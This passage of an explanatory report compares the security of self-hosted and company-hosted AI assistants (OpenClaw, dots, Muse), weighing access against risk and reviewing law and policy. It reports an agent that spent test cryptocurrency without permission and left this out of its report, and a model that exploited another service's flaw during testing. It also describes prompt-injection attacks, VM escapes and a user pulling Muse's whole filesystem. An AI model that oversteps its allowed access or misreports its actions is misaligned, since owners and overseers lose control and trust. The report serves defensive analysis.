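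| What needs approval | Nothing, for commands | New websites, saved logins, and other actions depending on the owner's rules | Sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something |

Muse also has the kind of limit Elena needed, since people can choose whether it only reads their email or sends it too, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). With read-only access, Muse couldn't email the payslip even if the false landlord's agent fooled it. If Elena allowed it to send email, it would ask her before sending the payslip, which helps only if she doubts the story. Muse can also pay with a single-use card number, so a dishonest shop can't charge it again.

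Both companies say they tested their security. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha describes red teaming, in which testers attack the system, and a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Meta opened the bounty to everyone at launch and pays up to $300,000 for a report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. OpenAI reports "extensive penetration testing" by its own models and outside firms as part of its partnership with Linq, the company that carries text messages between dots and their owners. An owner can't learn from these lists of methods how often the attacks worked. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI also acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

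### What a company can do better

When OpenClaw's developers fixed the four Claw Chain flaws, they protected only the owners who installed the new version. OpenAI and Meta can update all their customers' assistants themselves, and those customers have no proxy or gateway password to misconfigure.

The same control lets a company add new powers to assistants that people already use. Dots gained the ability to use saved logins two months after launch. OpenAI made Dots available to organizations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan from 18 November unless an administrator opted out, although each employee still has to create one.

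Moving the assistant to the cloud protects whatever else is on the owner's computer. A new cloud computer has no family photos or forgotten keys, like the one Steinberger's assistant found, until the owner puts them there. An owner can get most of this benefit by running OpenClaw on a separate computer, but has to buy and maintain the machine.

Hosted assistants can also have simpler rules about who may contact them. Only the owner can text a dot, and it can text nobody else. OpenAI says this arrangement gives the dot no access to the owner's other conversations, whereas an Android phone paired with OpenClaw could share all its text messages. But the owner's texts to the dot pass through Linq, a company many owners have never heard of.

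Meta worked with each outside service on Muse's first connectors, which link it to services such as email, and wrote the instructions for using them. Using these connectors is safer than installing a stranger's skill from ClawHub. But Muse can also write its own connector for a service that Meta has not included. Meta may not have checked that code, although the virtual machine limits what it can reach.

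Monitoring is another advantage of company-run assistants. Sheasha says that Meta uses separate models to inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to detect prompt injection. A company with millions of users could also notice the same phishing email arriving in thousands of inboxes, which no single OpenClaw owner can do, but it would have to examine material from its customers' mail.

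Providers don't always control their own agents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In one, a research agent spent cryptocurrency from a test wallet without permission and left this out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, from the family of models that powers Muse, exploited a flaw in another company's service during an outside test that somebody had configured incorrectly. These cases happened in research and testing, so they are weak evidence about how dots or Muse behave for customers.

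### A flaw that could reach everyone

Many virtual machines share one physical computer, and Muse relies on KVM, part of the Linux operating system, to keep them apart. A flaw in KVM could allow a VM escape, in which a program in one virtual machine reaches the physical computer or other people's virtual machines.

Meta's engineers found several such flaws shortly before the launch, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases, according to an anonymous source at Meta and documents that Koebler saw. At least one was related to a KVM flaw that became public in July.

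Three Meta executives confirmed "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" in an internal post. Engineers began strengthening the system on 27 August, 12 days before the launch. The work took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after people had started connecting their accounts. The engineers reduced what Muse could reach inside Meta and restricted the network addresses it could contact. Koebler's source, a single anonymous person, called the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler notes that a hurried security push before a major launch isn't unusual. Meta told him it was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

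The episode is also an argument for company-hosted assistants. Several of Meta's security teams worked on the problem, and their fixes protected every user. Someone running OpenClaw in a KVM virtual machine at home would have had to hear about the July flaw and install the update themselves.

Outside researchers found other flaws after the launch. One reported a weakness through the bug bounty that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Reuters adds that Meta initially rated the weakness at the third-highest level of its severity scale and strengthened Muse's safety warning. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page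 expose a user's private chats. In February, a web page had also been enough to take over OpenClaw.

These reports describe what an attacker could have done, which is weaker evidence of harm than a known theft. They all concern Muse, but that doesn't show that dots are safer, because Muse is older and Meta pays outsiders well to attack it.

Suppose ten million people run their own assistants, and attackers steal data from one in every 1,000 of them each year, or 10,000 people. Now suppose one company hosts all ten million assistants, with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a breach that exposes everyone. The average falls to 5,000 victims a year, which halves each person's risk. Most years would have no victims, but a breach would expose all ten million people, who would all have to change their passwords at once.

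Nobody has measured either rate. Separate virtual machines are meant to confine a breach to one machine at a time, which would do much less damage than the example assumes. But an attacker will put far more effort into reaching ten million people's accounts than into reaching one person's Mac mini.

### What the provider can read

An OpenClaw owner who runs the assistant at home but uses Claude or GPT still sends the provider everything the model reads, such as the receipt in the iPad request. Only an owner who also runs the model at home avoids this.

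A hosting company also stores things the model may never have read, including files, login details and signed-in browser sessions. Those sessions are valuable to attackers because, as Notebookcheck points out, a stolen cookie can give them access to an account without the password or the second login step.

Meta says that it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Muse has no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from shopping. An owner who asks Muse to find the best price may therefore want to know whether Meta earns anything from the shop Muse picks. Dots also have a training setting, and Xcelcor recommends checking it before approving a login.

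These are promises about how a company will use data it can reach. In September, Meta announced a stronger protection, Muse Confidential VM, planned for later in the year. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the owner holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". The announcement implies that the standard version doesn't prevent such access. Encrypting the machine may not be enough. Sheasha says Muse sends limited data out of the virtual machine to run the model and to report on how the system is working, so Meta would have to protect that data separately.

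### Who can look inside

Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, as Eykholt and colleagues did to find weaknesses in it. Outsiders can't examine a hosted assistant this way because most of it runs on servers they can't reach.

In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), Peter James describes telling Muse to archive every file it could see and send the result to his Google Drive. Muse sent what appeared to be the entire Linux system for his session, which was 6.8 GB once unpacked. The files included Muse's internal documentation, code for connecting to other services, memory files, logs, and keys of the kind used to log in to other computers.

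James did not show that Muse could escape its container, and he had requested the files from his own account, so Muse was arguably right to send them. But Meta says nothing leaves without the Sentinel's approval, so the Sentinel presumably allowed a very large transfer to an outside service. If an attacker tricked Muse into requesting a similar transfer to a service the owner had already connected, the Sentinel would have to distinguish that request from one the owner wanted.

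Some companies invite outsiders in and give them deeper access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessments are better evidence than a company's description of its own product, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Eykholt and colleagues could read OpenClaw's code without anyone's permission.

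### Comparing OpenClaw with its derivatives

Attack tests on similar products could show whether hosting makes an assistant safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (April 2026) reports an overall attack success rate of 19.42% for OpenClaw and rates from 16.02% to 54.85% for five products derived from it.

These totals don't separate the effect of hosting from the effects of the model and the software. Pirch and colleagues found a difference this large when they changed only the model in OpenClaw. A fair test would run the same model with the same tools and permissions on both an owner's computer and a company's servers. Even that test wouldn't measure the risk of a breach at the company, because such tests attack one assistant at a time.

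An organization can also host assistants for its own staff. OpenAI describes doing this with persistent agents like OpenClaw, using sandboxes, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and activity logs. Its employees get central updates and monitoring without giving another company their passwords. Few households have a security team that could do this.

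## How much usefulness should be given up to reduce the possible damage?

A household without a security team can still choose what to connect to its assistant. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more "fun and interesting" but also more dangerous.

Small conveniences can require a lot of access. A writer for Cisco (2026), which makes networking and security products, wanted to text OpenClaw through iMessage with requests such as rebooking a restaurant. This required giving the Mac's terminal access to the whole disk and letting OpenClaw control the Messages app. The writer felt this was like handing over "a master key" and stopped to reconsider.

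### Chance times value

One way to compare set-ups is by expected loss, which is the chance that an attack succeeds in a given period multiplied by the amount the owner would lose. A 10% chance each year of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100 a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how often attackers try. If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 messages, this is 63% if *p* is 1% and 10% if *p* is 0.1%. Against the more resistant model, an attacker could get back to 63% by sending 1,000 messages, which costs very little by email.

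Real messages aren't independent. An assistant that ignores one phishing email will probably ignore 99 identical copies, so the formula overstates the risk from mass mailings, but it understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

### One household, three set-ups

Suppose the Novaks, a family of four, receive 100 hostile messages a year. They are considering three set-ups:

- **Full access.** The assistant can use the family's main mailbox, files, shopping accounts and online banking.
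- **Limited access.** It has its own computer, its own email address and a prepaid card that never holds more than $200. The family forwards it the mail it needs, and it can write only to approved contacts.
- **Read-only access.** It sees the forwarded mail and the family calendar, and can only report to the family in a private chat.

All the money values in the table are invented. The calculation assumes the family suffers the full loss once if any attack succeeds during the year.

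| Set-up | Tasks lost | Value of help per year | Loss if an attack succeeds | Expected loss, *p* = 1% | Expected loss, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | None | $3,000 | $10,000 | $6,340 | $952 |
| Limited access | Searching old mail, answering new contacts, paying large bills | $2,400 | $500 | $317 | $48 |
| Read-only access | The same, plus all sending, booking and buying | $1,000 | $50 | $32 | $5 |

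The read-only assistant could still cost the family $50 if a hostile email made it report a false bill and the family paid it.

If the Novaks give the weaker model full access, their expected loss is $6,340. Switching to the more resistant model cuts it to $952, while keeping the weaker model and limiting its access cuts it to $317. Limiting access helps more because it divides the possible loss by 20, while the more resistant model divides the chance of a successful attack by less than seven. Switching models would reduce the expected loss more only if the limits still left more than about $1,500 at risk.

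The Novaks can also do both, but they must still weigh the remaining risk against the help they lose. With the more resistant model, limited access is worth $2,352 a year after subtracting the expected loss, compared with $2,048 for full access and $995 for read-only access. Full access becomes the best choice once the yearly chance of a successful attack falls below about 6%. Two sensible people with the same possessions can therefore choose different levels of access because they disagree about how easily a model can be fooled.

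### What the calculation leaves out

Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A certain loss of $1,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million have the same expected loss, but only the second could force a family out of its home. Some losses also can't sensibly be given a dollar value. If a stranger read the Novaks' daughter's medical records, for example, no amount of money could undo it. The Novaks might therefore first rule out any set-up whose worst case they couldn't live with, then use expected loss only to choose among the rest.

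The table also includes only the Novaks' own losses. Their mailbox contains messages from relatives and friends, who gain nothing from the assistant but would also suffer from a leak. If the family leaves these people out, it will give the assistant too much access.

The table assumes 100 hostile messages regardless of what the assistant can reach, but attackers may send more if they learn that it can use a bank account. With 300 messages and *p* at 0.1%, the chance of a successful attack is 26%, and the expected loss with full access rises from $952 to about $2,590. With limited access, fewer hostile messages may reach the assistant, because strangers don't know its own address and the family chooses which mail to forward.

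Finally, the table leaves out the assistant's own mistakes, which limits on spending and sending would also make cheaper.

### What narrower access costs in tests

There is little direct evidence on how many tasks an assistant can still complete with less access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) comes fairly close. Noyan trained a small language model to predict from an office task's description which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, the task required. The 600 tasks came from an invented company with six departments, and Noyan set aside 100 of them for testing.

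Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the unnecessary exposure that would exist if every agent had every permission, using a measure that gives dangerous permissions more weight. Also limiting agents to the permissions predicted for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have failed or had to ask someone for it. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the predictions reduced this to 11%, but also granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

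The 84.4% somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts needed permissions that the system removed by mistake. A system that removed every permission would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its predictions precise, and none of the tested settings met both criteria. The study also compared lists of permissions without running the tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the affected tasks an agent could have finished another way.

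In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) ran tasks to test checks on individual actions rather than reduced access. They work for Wajo and tested its assistant, Fo, in a simulated world of shops, landlords and friends. Some tasks contained traps, such as a user who seemed to want a message sent but had not approved it. Fo's guardrails either held such messages until the user answered or removed private details from them.

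With the guardrails, the share of trap runs without a violation rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of ordinary errands completed barely changed, from 70% to 71%. The guardrails had small drawbacks. When the user did want Fo to act, it did so in 91% of runs, down from 93%. The privacy guardrail often removed details that the user had asked to share, such as travel dates.

OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands and avoided violations in 74% of the trap runs. This is weak evidence that OpenClaw is the worse assistant, because it had fewer tools and Wajo designed the test. The comparison of Fo with and without guardrails is more useful, since everything else stayed the same. It suggests that a well-targeted check can reduce usefulness much less than removing a permission does. A poorly targeted check can still reduce it a lot, as the file protection did when it held up most ordinary memory updates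 along with the malicious ones.

An assistant given only the access it needs for one task may be unable to do the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an assistant to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. The job needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the programmer can reach. A read-only token for the one project would have prevented a reported attack in which a hostile instruction got an agent to publish private code. But that token would not be enough if the programmer next asked the assistant to fix a failing build.

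Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the assistant a small amount of permanent access and letting it borrow more for a limited time. Each temporary permission would use up part of a budget, with powerful permissions using more, and the software would refuse dangerous combinations altogether. The assistant would see how much of the budget each permission uses when choosing how to do a job. The researchers have not tested the idea.

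A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. To find a delivery date, for example, an assistant could search the owner's mailbox or sign in to the shop. Either is enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) recommends showing such alternatives to the person who approves the access. This makes sense because the Novaks may care much more about their emails than about their shopping history.

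Researchers don't yet agree on how to compare these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. Without those figures, a system can look excellent because it blocks almost everything the assistant tries to do.

Owners often give their assistants more access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about people's own experience with OpenClaw. Posts about what the assistant could do alone often described giving it more access, and one user was working on getting it a phone number and a debit card. Among posts mainly about what the assistant could access and who controlled that access, only 44.4% showed the writer's concern being satisfied.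 People who post on Reddit aren't typical owners, but the posts suggest that many people widen access before they are comfortable with the limits.

### Who should accept the risk?

OpenClaw's maintainers think an informed owner should be free to accept the risk. OpenClaw's February 2026 documentation says that no set-up is "perfectly secure" and advises owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that some security changes had taken features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop threats from other users that a person with a private assistant never faces.

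This is a reasonable position for someone who knows the risks, keeps backups and uses the assistant alone, because that owner gets the benefit and suffers most of the loss. OpenClaw can ask for approval before every command, but deliberately leaves this off by default. Turning it on would also stop the assistant from working overnight, which may be why the owner installed it. The maintainers don't claim that the current limits are good enough. In May, OpenClaw called the concern about its power "fair", but argued that a powerful assistant need not be "blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit". Version 2.0 added one-time approvals that expire if an automation starts behaving differently, according to TechSpot.

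Critics reply that most people never change a default, so the developers are making the choice for them. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco wrote that security in OpenClaw "is an option, but it is not built in". The Register, a technology news site, similarly complained that version 2.0 had made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

The critics' best argument concerns people who can't judge the risk. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three barriers: these owners may not understand the danger, may not know what to do about it, and may be unable to carry out the instructions they find. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Safe defaults protect beginners a great deal, because a beginner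 may not know that there is a sandbox to switch on. They inconvenience experts little, because an expert can switch the sandbox off in a minute.

People can want safe defaults and still want a useful assistant. Another writer for Cisco uses OpenClaw to plan the children's schedules, check the school lunch menu and follow their tennis draws, and is "terrified" of how exposed it could be. The writer wants limits that the assistant can't override. Cisco has an interest in arguing for such limits because it sells security products and was announcing a tool of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on buying anything.

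An employee who connects a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox saves time, but the employer and its customers suffer if it leaks their data. Some people would therefore keep such assistants off work machines, because even a well-informed employee can't accept that risk for others. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* advises companies to state clearly whether staff may run personal agents with their work identities.

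Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* suggests that some tasks, perhaps including financial transactions, may be too risky to delegate. It notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, an earlier assistant, required approval before sending email and refused to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw leaves both decisions to its owner. Trend Micro sells security products, but its comparison shows that a developer can block a few dangerous tasks and allow the rest.

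Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could settle. Steinberger's argument is stronger if most owners are knowledgeable and use OpenClaw alone than if many are beginners or share it with others, and a good survey could find out which is true. Researchers could also measure how many useful tasks fail when the sandbox is on by default, and how many owners then switch it off. If nearly all of them switched it off in the first week, the default that critics favour would protect few people.

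Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose a safe default prevented one serious loss a year among every 1,000 beginners but annoyed every expert. Somebody would still have to decide whether the experts should put up with it. The maintainers' appeal to an owner's freedom is strongest when only the owner can get hurt, and it doesn't justify making the Novaks' relatives bear part of the risk.

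### What governments and employers have decided

In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing concerns including data leaks and unauthorized deletion of data. China's national cybersecurity emergency centre also issued an alert about the program. Yet several local governments in technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. The two policies can be consistent, since a leak from a bank harms its depositors, while a start-up that tries OpenClaw on its own data mostly puts itself at risk. But they conflict if the start-up's customers include the same banks.

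Microsoft partly changed its position on OpenClaw within a few months. In February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to that of a virus. According to the security company Penligent, Microsoft advised people to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code and try it only in complete isolation, with separate accounts that have few privileges. By May, Microsoft was testing its own OpenClaw-based program, ClawPilot, on its staff. Its later product Scout still fits the earlier advice not to run OpenClaw under a person's normal login, because it gives agents their own identities.

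IT departments in most organizations ban personal AI agents by default, according to Lin (2026) in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog. Lin bases this on feedback from organizations, not a survey, and was announcing a version meant to persuade them to allow these agents. The new version adds firm boundaries between users, detailed permissions and records of what agents do. Red Hat and OpenAI were already piloting it in September, though Lin recommended it only for internal trials.

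A ban may not stop people from using the software. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organizations had OpenClaw installations that their IT departments had not approved. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for heads of security, warns that employees may adopt it whatever their employer says. A hidden installation can be worse than an approved one, because nobody checks its settings or notices when it leaks data. An employer that bans the software therefore has a reason to offer a safer alternative, at least for the tasks that tempt people to break the rule.

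Zheng and colleagues report that six authorities, including America's CISA and National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, issued joint guidance that urges organizations to adopt agents carefully and sets out ways to secure them, but doesn't call for a general ban. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to sell digital products with secure default settings, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. The law exempts non-commercial open-source software and places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects, so it may change commercial assistants more than OpenClaw.

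*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of limiting access among developers, who should limit permissions to the current task, those who deploy an agent, who should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms, which should provide isolation. This division works for a company with staff for each job. When the Novaks install OpenClaw at home, they become the deployer, and if they run it on their own computer, there is no cloud platform to isolate it.

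### Who pays when something goes wrong?

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as an open problem. Responsibility could fall on the owner who granted the access, the assistant's developers, the company that made the model, the author of a skill, or the attacker, who is the obvious person to blame but often the hardest to find.

An owner would probably struggle to recover money from OpenClaw's developers. They publish it under the MIT licence, which offers the software without warranty and disclaims liability for damage. Such a disclaimer may not always hold up in court, and it can bind only people who accepted the licence, which the Novaks' relatives did not.

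People who use an assistant can't count on avoiding liability by blaming the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned a company and a chatbot, so it doesn't settle what a private owner owes when an assistant acts against instructions.

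The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against commercial developers. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. If a defect in a commercial assistant destroyed the Novaks' family photos, they might have a claim under the directive. If the assistant emailed their payslips to a stranger, they would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

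Even a clear rule that owners must pay for their assistants' actions would help only victims who know whom to sue, unlike Scott Shambaugh.
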